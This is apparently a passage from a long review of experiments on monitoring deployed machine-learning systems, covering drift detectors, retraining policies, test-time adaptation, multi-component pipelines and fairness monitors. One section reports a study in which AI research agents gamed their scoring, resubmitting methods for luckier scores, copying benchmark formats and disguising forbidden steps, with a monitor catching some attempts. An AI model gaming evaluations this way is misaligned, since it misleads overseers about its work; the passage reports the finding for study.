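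Goals can change too. If the bank's directors decide to accept a default rate of 6%, a loop with a fixed set point of 4% will keep pushing the rate back toward 4%. A design called DYNAMICO, which Mahdavi Hezavehi also describes, uses separate feedback loops to manage the goals, adapt the system and update the monitoring. This gives the software a dedicated way to handle changes of goal, but it also adds loops that interact. If the set point keeps moving before the bank has measured the effect of its last correction, the loop may never settle, even with a safe gain.

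## Experiments on detection

Operators who lack labels often watch for drift in a model's inputs or predictions and use it to estimate performance, according to Naveed and colleagues. Controlled experiments can test whether this works, because researchers have all the labels and usually know when the data changed. They can measure how often an alarm about the inputs coincides with a fall in performance, and how often performance falls without an alarm.

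### Early tests on images

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They altered the test images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating and shifting the images, removing images of one class, or making *adversarial* changes, which are tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images.

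The typical detector reduced every image to a short list of numbers. A *two-sample test* then checked whether those numbers had the same distribution in the old and new images, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The best detector used an ordinary image classifier's probabilities for each class. It detected 47% of the changes after 100 new images, 70% after 1,000 and 79% after 10,000. It detected 54% of the large changes with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of the small ones.

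Some of the changes the detectors found were harmless. In one test, the old photographs showed objects from angles between 0° and 175°, and the new ones showed them from the other side. The detectors flagged the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not drop. They also found a difference between MNIST's training and test sets, which researchers had assumed to be random samples of the same images. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

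To identify harmful changes, Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to distinguish new images from old ones. A person then labels the new images that this classifier rates as most unlike the old ones. If the original model gets many of them wrong, the change is probably harmful. This requires 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling every new image. However, it tests the model on the most unusual images, so it could exaggerate the harm when most new images are ordinary.

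Garg and colleagues estimated accuracy directly, using the confidence threshold described earlier. Their estimates differed from true accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points for natural changes to ImageNet's large collection of photographs, 1.6 points for Amazon reviews, and 3.9 points for artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

The estimates were much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar things, such as dog breeds that were not in the model's training data. In four tests of this kind, the estimates were off by an average of 6.6, 10.6, 11.4 and 18.3 percentage points. With errors of that size, a bank could not tell whether its model's accuracy had fallen from 90% to 85%.

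### Ageing models and the 91% figure

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) reported in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* that models got worse with age in 91% of combinations of model type and dataset. People often misquote this figure as the share of deployed models that deteriorate.

The study used 32 datasets: two on the weather in Basel, four on waiting times at hospital outpatient facilities, 15 on flight delays at American airports, and 11 on share prices. The researchers tried four standard model types on each: ridge regression (a form of linear regression), random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. That makes 128 combinations, so 91% is about 116 of them.

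For each combination, they simulated 20,000 deployments. They chose a random release date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from a random number of days later. Then they divided the later error by the error at release:

relative error = (mean squared error after the delay) / (mean squared error at release).

A ratio of 1 means that age made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that the squared error doubled.

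The 91% figure doesn't measure how much worse the models became. The paper gives no threshold for counting a combination as degraded, so a slow rise in error may count the same as a sudden one. The combinations are also far from independent, because flight delays and share prices account for 26 of the 32 datasets. All the models predict numbers, so the result doesn't directly apply to classifiers or language models. For shares, the ratio can rise even when the model is as good as before. If a share doubles in price, the same percentage error gives four times the squared error, unless the researchers rescale the prices first.

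Vela and colleagues tested only models that predicted well at release, and excluded datasets with sudden jumps in the value to be predicted. Some models still failed abruptly after a long period of good results. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year before its error began to climb, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same data. A monitor that uses only the inputs would have received identical data for both models, so it could not have distinguished the failing model from the accurate one.

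The researchers conclude that data drift alone cannot explain such failures, and that operators cannot use it alone to decide when to retrain. But they did not run drift detectors alongside the models, so the study does not show how often performance falls without an alarm.

### Medical images

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a natural change in data caused by the arrival of COVID-19. They collected 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, had taken between 2016 and 2020, and used a model for detecting 14 conditions. During the pandemic, a new kind of lung damage became common and many other patients stayed away from hospitals.

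The detectors compared samples of 500 X-rays from different months. One used a compressed version of each image, another used the model's predictions, and a third combined the two. The combined detector detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, after some delay. The model's performance barely changed, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with a condition a higher score than a random patient without it.

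The stable AUROC doesn't show that the change behind the alarm was harmless or that the model was safe for the new patients, because AUROC covers only the 14 conditions, and COVID-19 was not one of them. An average over 14 conditions can also hide changes in individual ones. When the researchers increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for some individual conditions changed more.

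Kore and colleagues also created gradual changes in the mix of patients, from 5% to 50%, with samples of 4,000 X-rays. The combined detector detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only at 30%, and in men only at 40%. With samples of 500, it never detected the increase in men. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

An alarm that tracks changes in a model's inputs can be useful even when measured performance looks stable. In a simplified version of a published example, a model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and a hospital checks it every month on a sample of 90 men and 10 women. Measured accuracy is 90.8%. If women become 90% of the patients, true accuracy falls to 81.2%, but the monthly check still gives 90.8% until someone changes the sample. Monitoring the patient mix would reveal the problem.

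Results from other experiments on medical images differ on how closely input alarms follow performance. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a model that combines tissue images with text. Every detector could tell apart images from the new and original sites, but a shift did not reliably indicate a fall in performance. A different scanner or stain can change how an image looks without making the diagnosis harder.

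*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* tested a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. The researchers suddenly switched to X-rays from a different equipment maker, age group or hospital department. Each time, performance fell and their detector flagged the change, although the signal was weakest for images from the emergency department.

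### Detectors that should ignore harmless changes

Newer detectors are designed to raise an alarm only if the model is likely to perform worse. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. A PFN, or prior-fitted network, is a model trained on millions of artificial data tables. Given a table of labelled cases and new, unlabelled ones, it predicts the missing labels without further training.

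Their detector, CALD, uses the model's willingness to change its mind:

1. It records the model's predictions for a batch of new cases.
2. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict those predictions, while still giving correct answers for a set of old labelled cases.
3. It measures the remaining error on the old cases.
4. It raises an alarm if that error is lower than in 95% of earlier runs with ordinary data.

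When the new cases resemble the old ones, contradicting the predictions on the new cases also damages the answers for the old cases, so error on the old cases stays high. That error falls when the new cases are very different, because the two aims interfere less. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the method works for extreme changes. The condition in their theorem did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it, so the evidence for ordinary changes is experimental.

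They compared CALD with 15 earlier detectors on 14 changes, in batches of 128 cases. The data included incomes, credit defaults, heart disease, photographs of birds and online comments, with the images and texts converted to numbers. They called a change harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which divided the 14 changes equally. The table gives average alarm rates for some of the detectors, calculated from the published results:

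| Detector | What it uses | Alarms on harmful changes | Alarms on harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The model's highest class probability | 95% | 55% |
| Output comparison | The distribution of the model's predictions | 88% | 53% |
| MMD | A two-sample test on the data | 94% | 83% |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from known cases | 86% | 86% |
| GradOrth | How the model's parameters would respond to the new cases | 76% | 36% |
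| CALD with TabPFN | Retraining, on one PFN | 77% | 53% |
| CALD with TabICL | Retraining, on another PFN | 95% | 43% |

Fourteen of the 15 earlier detectors have results for every dataset. On average, they raised an alarm for 80% of harmful batches and about 65% of harmless ones. Since half of the changes were harmful, about 55% of the alarms coincided with a real fall in performance, which is little better than chance. If only one change in ten were harmful, about 12% of the alarms would be correct. The nearest-neighbours detector missed 90% of the batches in one test on photographs, even though accuracy there fell by 12.4 points.

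On Adult Income, a dataset about people's earnings, the model's accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the change, but 12 of the 15 earlier detectors raised an alarm on almost every batch. The alarms correctly indicated that the inputs had changed, but an operator who replaced the model because of them would have removed one that was performing better than before.

Two of the changes counted as harmless reduced accuracy by 4.4 and 4.5 points, just under the 4.8-point cut-off, and many operators would want to hear about them. Excluding both lowers the alarm rate on harmless changes only slightly, from about 65% to about 61%.

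With TabICL, CALD caught as many harmful batches as the simple confidence monitor and raised fewer alarms on harmless ones, but the entire reduction in false alarms came from Adult Income. On the other six harmless changes, the confidence monitor raised no alarm 52% of the time and CALD 50%. Nguyen and colleagues describe the remaining false alarms as the realistic limit for a monitor of this kind. Accuracy changes only if cases move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, but a monitor cannot locate that region without labels, so it also reacts to movement elsewhere.

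Researchers don't always agree on which changes are harmless. *USAD* (2026), a study of a detector for adversarial images, uses CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of test photographs for CIFAR-10, as a harmless change. The detector raised alarms on fewer than 10% of batches of these photographs, which counts as a success in that study. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, accuracy fell by 12.4 points on CIFAR-10.1, so raising no alarm would count as a failure. The two studies use different models, and a change that harms one model may not harm another.

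Another approach is to estimate how a detected change affects the model. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce the change in old labelled data and test the model on the result. To do this correctly, they have to know whether the population changed or a data fault altered the records, since both can produce the same shift. In experiments with real datasets and simulated faults, separating the two causes generally gave better estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would help. Such a test could show the bank whether to fix a faulty payroll feed first.

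### Adding a few labels

Even a small number of labels can reveal a drop in performance that a monitor without labels misses. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* tests this on an image classifier, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The researchers gradually added noise to the images, and the classifier's average error passed the permitted level at step 600. A monitor that used only the labelled images raised an alarm at about step 800. The prediction-powered monitor, which also used a second model's predictions for the unlabelled images, raised one at about step 760. A third monitor, which used no labels, never raised an alarm during the test.

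The same paper includes an experiment with a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, which answered questions about subjects such as medicine and everyday social situations. From step 200, the researchers gave it harder questions, chosen because another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had answered them wrongly. The average error passed the limit at step 280. The monitor that used only labels raised an alarm at about step 530, and the one that also used guesses raised an alarm at about step 500.

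Better guesses led to earlier alarms. With guesses from GPT-4.1, the alarm came at step 450 on average, compared with step 509 for the weakest of the five models tested. All these delays are long partly because the monitor averages the error over all steps since release, including the 200 good ones. The tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default, and an operator who wanted fewer false alarms would have to wait longer.

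In this experiment, the questions changed while the language model stayed the same. A company that rents a language model can have the opposite problem if the provider updates the model while customers' questions stay the same. Monitoring the questions would not detect this change, but checking a random sample of answers would still work because it measures errors whatever their cause.

### How the tests differ from real monitoring

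Many of the changes in these experiments are sudden and complete. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulates 60 days of monitoring with 100 images a day. Its simulated changes include switching from adults' chest X-rays to children's, and from chest X-rays to other kinds of radiograph. A hospital is more likely to see a slow change in its mix of patients, which is harder to detect. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the best detector found 86% of changes that affected every image, but only 66% of those that affected a tenth of the images, even with 10,000 images.

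Experimenters know that their baseline data contain no drift, and they can draw as many samples as they need to set an alarm limit, but a bank's reference data may already include a bad month or a faulty feed. Normal seasonal changes also make drift harder to identify. Vela and colleagues found yearly cycles in the errors of some models even where the data had no visible seasons. A monitor that compares July with January could raise the same alarm every year, and the bank would have to decide whether to treat the season as drift.

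Researchers can tune a detector on the changes it is supposed to find, which an operator cannot do for a change that hasn't happened yet. For their main results, Nguyen and colleagues tuned CALD's learning rate separately for each dataset and model, using data they knew had shifted. They acknowledge that their mathematical limit on false alarms doesn't cover this procedure. With one fixed learning rate, average detection was similar and false alarms on unchanged data stayed close to the limit, so the tuning probably made little difference on average. But this test used the same collection of datasets, and a new application could need a different learning rate.

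Kore and colleagues did not correct for repeated testing in the COVID-19 experiment, so some alarms may be due to chance, although the changes were obvious to the hospital's radiologists.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how often performance falls without an alarm. All 14 changes in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues affected the inputs, so every detector had something to find, yet the earlier detectors still missed a fifth of the harmful batches. The researchers exclude concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, which no monitor of inputs and predictions can detect. The share of real failures that such monitors miss therefore depends on how common concept drift is, which researchers cannot measure in experiments where they choose the changes.

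## Experiments on automatic correction

To find out whether an automatic correction helps, researchers have to compare the corrected system with an unchanged one. They should also compare it with a system updated on a simple schedule, such as monthly retraining, because a schedule needs no monitor. They should check for side effects too, since a correction can improve the statistic that triggered the alarm while making something else worse. Most experiments include only some of these checks.

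### When to retrain

A simple policy is to retrain whenever the model's error rises. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), a paper on Amazon's monitoring service, compares this policy with retraining at regular intervals in a simulation where the model drifts. For the same number of retrainings, retraining when error rose gave a clearly lower average error. However, Amazon was testing its own idea, and the drift was artificial.

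Results on real data are less favourable. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) treats each retraining as equivalent to a number of wrong predictions. An operator who equates a five-second retraining with 150 errors would accept 30 extra errors to save one second. The paper's algorithm, CARA, also estimates the errors caused by keeping the old model. For each new case, it finds similar recent cases with known labels and counts how many the model gets wrong. It then subtracts the same estimate for the model's training data. Without this subtraction, the bank might retrain whenever it received more applications from a group whose repayments are hard to predict, even if retraining could not improve those predictions.

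One version of CARA retrains when the estimated cost passes a threshold. Another follows a fixed schedule, with the interval that worked best on past data. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared both with never retraining and with two drift detectors that trigger a retraining at every alarm: ADWIN, described earlier, and DDM, which raises an alarm when the error rate rises past a limit. The table gives each policy's cost as a percentage above the best possible sequence of decisions in hindsight, averaged over a range of retraining prices:

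| Policy | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 17% | 141% | 189% |
| Tuned schedule | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| CARA with a threshold | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| Retrain when ADWIN raises an alarm | 286% | 86% | 74% |
| Retrain when DDM raises an alarm | 157% | 100% | 57% |

The tuned schedule cost less than both drift detectors on all three datasets. On the electricity price dataset, never retraining cost even less. ADWIN triggered an average of 20 retrainings on that dataset, while the best sequence in hindsight had between two and three.

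CARA's advantage comes partly from how it is measured. The costs in the table include the estimated cost of keeping an old model, and CARA uses the same estimate to make its decisions. On average, the detectors were at least as accurate as CARA. For electricity prices, they reached 72% and 73% accuracy, compared with 68% for CARA with a threshold. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis report that CARA is more accurate than the detectors, but this holds where the retraining cost is low, not on average over the whole range of retraining costs.

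Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, use the model's actual errors instead. Their cost is

α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods),

where α is the price of a retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If the bank decides 1,000 applications a quarter and a retraining costs as much as 100 wrong decisions, α is 0.1.

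They also prove that the best policy retrains at most T − √(α/L) times, where T is the number of periods and L is the largest difference in error rate between a model and the one trained a period later. If the bank plans for eight quarters, L is one percentage point and α = 0.1, the limit is 8 − √10 ≈ 4.8, so the bank should retrain at most four times. If a retraining costs as much as 900 wrong decisions, the limit is below zero and the bank should keep its model.

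To choose the dates, their method forecasts the errors of models that don't exist yet:

1. Record how well each past model did on data from each later period.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts the error rate from the training date, the test date, the gap between them and the amount of drift.
3. Use the regression and its uncertainty to forecast the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model.
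4. Compare the two at a pessimistic level, the 95th percentile, and choose the cheaper option.

Regol and colleagues tested the method on two artificial datasets and five real ones, including flight delays, suspicious reviews and wildlife photographs. It had the lowest cost on every dataset except flight delays, where a version of CARA had a slightly lower cost. The method's costs were 2% to 19% lower than those of CARA's tuned schedule.

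The main comparison doesn't include a policy of never retraining, but two policies in the detailed results for electricity prices never retrained when the retraining cost was high (α = 0.9). CARA had a cost of 2.78, and the best policy in hindsight had a cost of 2.68. They made the same decisions, so the difference of 0.1 can't reflect their quality. The new method's cost of 2.69 is therefore no evidence that it beats leaving the model alone. When the retraining cost was low (α = 0.1), the method did help. Its cost was 2.24, compared with 2.54 for the schedule and about 2.7 for CARA, which hardly ever retrained.

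Both studies assume that labels arrive promptly with each batch of data, which isn't true for loans. Their main results cover only costs, accuracy and the number of retrainings, so they don't show whether a retrained model did worse for some group of cases.

### Switching between stored models

A system can avoid retraining by keeping several models and switching between them. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis mention earlier methods of this kind, one of which weighs each model's error, memory use and running time.

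Switching between existing models should work best when old conditions return. In one of the artificial datasets, the correct answers reverse every ten batches, so the data alternates between two states. The best retraining policy in hindsight retrained about 11 times and reached 76% accuracy. A system with one good model for each state could switch between them instead of retraining, although it would still need some labels to detect each reversal. The comparison doesn't include such a system, so its advantage is expected but untested. Conditions also have to repeat closely enough for an existing model to fit. A bank with one loan-default model for normal years and another for recessions has no suitable model for a new kind of crisis.

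### Models that adjust to unlabelled data

*Test-time adaptation* changes a model while it is in use, using only unlabeled incoming data. Most experiments use image classifiers. Tent, a well-known method, adjusts some of the model's parameters after each batch of images to make its predictions more confident. It does this by lowering their *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If a model gives two classes probabilities of 60% and 40%, the entropy is 0.67. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.33.

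Tent, which adjusts a model to reduce the entropy of its predictions, can help when images become blurred or noisy and the model's best guess is still usually right. But it also makes the model more confident in its wrong answers, and those errors affect later adjustments. Entropy is lowest when the model is completely certain, so a model could minimize it by giving every image the same label with full confidence. Researchers say that a model has *collapsed* when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model.

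Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, suspected that earlier tests were too short to reveal collapse. They built a test with 7.5 million images per run, ten times the previous length, in which one kind of distortion gradually replaces another. They then compared existing methods with a very simple one of their own, also called RDumb, which restores the original model after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. The table shows accuracy for some of the methods:

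| Method | Shorter test | Long test, medium difficulty | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% | 20.5% |
| Recomputed averages only | 31.5% | 27.9% | 28.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% | 25.8% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% | 37.9% |

ETA ignores uncertain predictions and those that resemble earlier ones. It performed very well in the shorter test, but only 1.1% of its answers were correct in the long test. EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the original parameters, which prevented this collapse. RDumb makes essentially the same adjustments as ETA but also resets the model, so its higher accuracy of 38.9% in the long test comes from the resets.

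The method in the second row is a useful baseline. Many image classifiers rescale their internal signals with averages from the training data. This method recomputes those averages for each new batch, without further learning. On average, it beat every more elaborate method that Press and colleagues tested except EATA.

EATA's protection was not reliable either. When the classifier was a vision transformer instead, EATA's accuracy in the long test was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb. EATA beat RDumb on only two of nine classifiers, by less than half a percentage point each time. Returning to an earlier version on a fixed schedule therefore worked as well as, or better than, methods designed to prevent collapse.

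Resets are not the only remedy. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, studied methods with two copies of the model. One copy, the "student", learns from the predictions of the other, the "teacher". The teacher changes slowly, because after each step its parameters become

0.999 × (teacher's old parameters) + 0.001 × (student's parameters).

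The teacher drifts despite this averaging, which researchers expected to keep it stable. The original model's share of the teacher shrinks by 0.1% at each step, to 37% after 1,000 steps and below 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their errors, and its worse predictions produce worse students.

Sójka and colleagues compared a slowly changing teacher with one that never changes. On a standard test, the unadapted model scored 18.0%. With one common training objective, the slowly changing teacher raised this to 27.3% and the fixed teacher to 28.8%. When the researchers repeated the sequence of images 20 times, the slowly changing teacher's student fell to 7.9%, while the fixed teacher's student reached 31.3%. Slowing the teacher further only delayed the decline. In one experiment, a teacher that changed ten times more slowly did better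 than the fixed one over 20 repetitions but much worse over 100.

The length of a test can therefore reverse its result. Even the 7.5 million images that Press and colleagues used equal less than three days of video at 30 frames per second. The distortions are also artificial and make images harder to recognise without changing the correct labels. Neither resets nor a fixed teacher would help if the correct labels changed but the images did not, which is a form of concept drift.

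### Changing the software around a model

A system can also correct itself while the model's parameters stay fixed. Chen and Feng (2026), in *MedForge-RSI*, simulated the deployment of a model that detects faked medical scans. It caught nearly all fakes but wrongly rejected at least 40% of genuine scans. The correction ran for 20 rounds:

1. The model classifies 40 new images, and the software compares its answers with the correct labels.
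2. The model receives its errors and generates proposals, such as a written note for similar cases or a small program that measures some feature of an image.
3. The software tests each proposal on the same 40 images and rejects it if the number of correct answers falls.
4. It then tests the proposal on 100 other labelled images and rejects it if it loses more than one correct answer.

On 2,000 new images, the best configuration was 87.9% accurate, compared with 76.5% for the unchanged detector. It accepted 89.3% of genuine scans, up from 53.8%, but caught only 86% of fakes, down from about 99%. If 100 of every 10,000 scans were fake, false alarms would drop from about 4,600 to 1,100, while missed fakes would rise from about 1 to 14. That change might be more welcome at a busy hospital than at an insurer looking for fraud.

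Chen and Feng also repeated some of their runs with different learning images. The configuration with the highest score on their main test, 87.0%, reached only 76.5% and 74.5% in two further runs. Its average of 79.3% is no better than the unchanged detector's 79.5%. The configuration that produced the 87.9% result combines three separate reviews of the errors and was more consistent on the main test, scoring 86.5% and 81.5% in two runs.

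A programming mistake disabled both acceptance tests for one batch of runs, so every proposed correction passed. One configuration finished at 69.5%, ten points below the unchanged detector. The same configuration later reached 87.0% with working tests, and Chen and Feng attribute the whole 17.5-point difference to the tests. However, 87.0% came from an unusually good run. The three-run average was 79.3%, which reduces the difference to about ten points.

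The tests did not prevent every failure, even when they worked. In one run the software accepted seven changes in the same round, each harmless alone. Together they made the detector too lenient, and by the end of the run it missed 28% of fakes. Its overall accuracy was 83%, higher than the unchanged detector's, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Chen and Feng then added a check that rejects a whole group of changes if the group strongly affects the detection of either genuine or fake scans.

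Another experiment rolled back to the best earlier version whenever accuracy fell by more than three points. This lowered the final accuracy by 4.5 points, apparently because it discarded useful later changes. The result is weak evidence against rollbacks, since the test had only 200 images and scores varied widely between runs.

The method also needs a supply of correct labels. In the simulation, these came from an existing collection, but a hospital would have to pay experts to check scans.

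### Improving one component of several

A correction that improves its own component can still harm the system, as when Wu and colleagues improved a depth model and car detection got worse. To explain such cases, they divide the error of a later component, beyond the unavoidable minimum, into three parts. A better earlier component can increase any of them:

- *Upstream error* remains even with the best possible later model, because the earlier output lacks something that the later model needs. A new income forecast may be more accurate on average because it does better for high earners, but worse around the 30,000 limit, where the bank needs it most.
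- *Downstream approximation error* arises when the later model is too simple to use what it receives. The new forecasts may have a curved relation to default risk, while the bank's default predictor can only fit a straight line.
- *Downstream estimation error* arises when the later model could use the new output but has too few examples to learn how. A more detailed forecast might need 50,000 past loans when the bank has 5,000.

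When a system has two earlier components, improving one can also make the final result worse if their errors had cancelled out. Wu and colleagues call this *upstream compatibility error*. Suppose a baker earns 35,000 and spends 30,000, with 5,000 of each in cash. The bank's forecasts miss the cash, so they give an income of 30,000 and spending of 25,000, and the difference of 5,000 is correct. If the bank then improves only the income forecast to include cash, the baker appears to have 10,000 left over.

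Retraining the default predictor may not solve this. The baker's forecasts are now 35,000 and 25,000, the same as those of an office worker who really saves 10,000 a year. The predictor used to receive different numbers for these two people and now cannot distinguish them. To prevent this, the bank would have to improve both forecasts together or give the predictor information about cash earnings.

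Wu and colleagues attribute the fall in car detection to upstream error and the fall in pedestrian detection to one of the two downstream errors. The results also depended on the later model. With a second type of detector, the pedestrian score hardly changed on the same measure, from 43.02 to 43.10, although it fell by about two points when the researchers scored positions as seen from above. Car detection was slightly worse with both detectors.

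Better depth estimates can still be very valuable. With the true depths, the first detector's score for cars rose from 39.91 to 68.06.

### Language models as part of the managing system

Language models can also do some of the managing system's work. Li and colleagues collected possible uses for each step of the MAPE-K loop. A model could turn unstructured log files into data for a monitor, forecast missing measurements, or read technical documentation and propose a plan. Several models with different roles could discuss the plan, and a model could explain it to a human supervisor. Two of the works they cite use language models to generate adaptation plans and to change the settings of faulty services.

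Li and colleagues found little of this research at the main conferences on self-adaptive systems, so they took much of their material from neighbouring fields. Their review is therefore more useful for learning what people could build than for judging whether the resulting systems perform better.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a large experiment from the AI company Anthropic. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct unwanted behaviour in small language models. The ten "alignment failures" included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying harmful instructions hidden in a document.

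For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, wrote a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. They could see one another's results and build on them. The score for each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

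(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

An increase from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5, and an increase from 0.5 to 0.55 counts as 0.1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values over three to five benchmarks. For the two values above, the mean is about 0.22. If one benchmark didn't improve at all, the mean was zero, so a method could not succeed by fixing only one form of the problem.

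On a further benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They worked on nearly all failures in Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues checked for side effects by testing mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. They disqualified a method if the trained model's entire confidence interval on any test lay below the original model's. This rule catches large losses but can miss small ones. The researchers acknowledge that the methods may have damaged abilities they did not measure, and they did not test whether the improvements last through extensive later training on other tasks.

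Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so chance inflates it. The participants also may not represent the strongest researchers. The study shows that agents can find useful methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour to run the model compared with the $150 an hour that the researchers received, but it doesn't show that agents are better at this research than people who can run their own experiments.

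A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step. None of the methods reported for the ten failures came from these attempts, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In another test, a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, corrected an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the corrected version scored 65% in the Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. However, Sonnet 5 had used that audit to choose its methods, so the result lacks the independent check that the main experiment had.

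In all these tests, people chose the failures and supplied the measurements before the agents began. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when research lacks such measurements and neither people nor agents can reliably judge the work, automating it may produce convincing results with serious errors that nobody notices. An acceptance test could not stop those errors, because nobody would know what to test.

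## Monitors for fairness and safety

Average accuracy can improve while one group's results get much worse. The hospital model described earlier was right for 92% of men but only 80% of women, yet it scored 90.8% on a sample that was nine-tenths men. If an older version had been right for 90% of each group, the new one would have passed a test of average accuracy.

A fairness monitor measures each group separately, so it has to know who belongs to which group, and each figure is based on fewer cases. A safety monitor has to predict breaches, because even a single collision breaches the standard and an alarm afterwards is too late. Monitoring for fairness and safety is also less developed. Naveed and colleagues found that performance and drift get far more attention than the responsible use of machine learning.

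### Two fairness standards for the bank

*Equal approval rates*, or demographic parity, means that the bank approves the same share of men and women, within a set limit. The bank can check this on the day of each decision because the check needs no labels.

*Equal error rates*, or equalized odds, means that the bank approves the same share of creditworthy men and women, and also the same share of men and women who would default. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, requires equal approval rates only among creditworthy applicants. To check either version, a monitor needs labels for all applicants, including those the bank refused.

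The bank can estimate the missing labels with the random loans described earlier. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 women, and 540 of them repay. It also lends to 20 of the other 400, and 12 of those repay, which suggests that about 240 of the 400 were creditworthy. The bank would then have approved 540 of 780 creditworthy women, or 69%. But with only 20 extra loans, the true figure could be anywhere from about 62% to 78%. (The bank's figures are invented here too.)

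Recent software makes such standards easier to write down. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present a tool that reads streams of records, much like those in Lawrence's design, and raises an alarm when a condition is met. They tried it on records from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The program's error rates differed widely between Black and White Americans. The monitor has to allow two years to see whether each person reoffends. In the tool's new notation, the rule for one of the two error rates takes 13 lines instead of 30.

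### A running estimate with a confidence interval

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, describe monitors that update their estimate after every decision. For equal approval rates, the method works as follows:

1. Pair the first man with the first woman, the second man with the second woman, and so on.
2. Score each pair 1 if the bank approved only the man, −1 if it approved only the woman, and 0 otherwise.
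3. Use the average score as the estimate of the gap.
4. Add and subtract a margin of √((2/n) · ln(2/δ)), where n is the number of pairs and δ is the accepted chance of error.

With δ = 5%, the margin is 8.6 percentage points after 1,000 pairs and 2.7 points after 10,000. Suppose the bank has approved 67% of men and 62% of women after 10,000 pairs. The gap is then between 2.3 and 7.7 points, so a monitor with a limit of two points raises an alarm.

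That margin is valid only at one moment chosen in advance. A monitor that checks continually needs a wider margin, and the paper's formula gives 6.2 points after 10,000 pairs. The interval then includes gaps below two points, so the monitor does not raise an alarm yet. If the measured gap stayed at five points, it would need about 43,000 pairs to raise one, compared with 8,200 for a monitor that checks only once.

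In simulations of a bank and a college, the estimates centred on the true values, and each update took less than a tenth of a millisecond. But the simulated systems never changed their behaviour, and the proofs assume that real systems don't either. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) explain why this matters by comparing decisions to tosses of a coin whose bias may change. The share of women a bank has approved so far is easy to count, but it can differ from their current chance of approval. For example, the bank may have approved 60% of women over the year but only 50% since last week's update. Without assumptions about how the coin changes, no monitor can guarantee a useful estimate of the long-run share of heads, because a coin that has always landed tails could start landing heads forever.

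An earlier paper from the same group, *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023), allows for applicants who change in response to the bank's decisions, but its guarantee holds only for one moment at a time.

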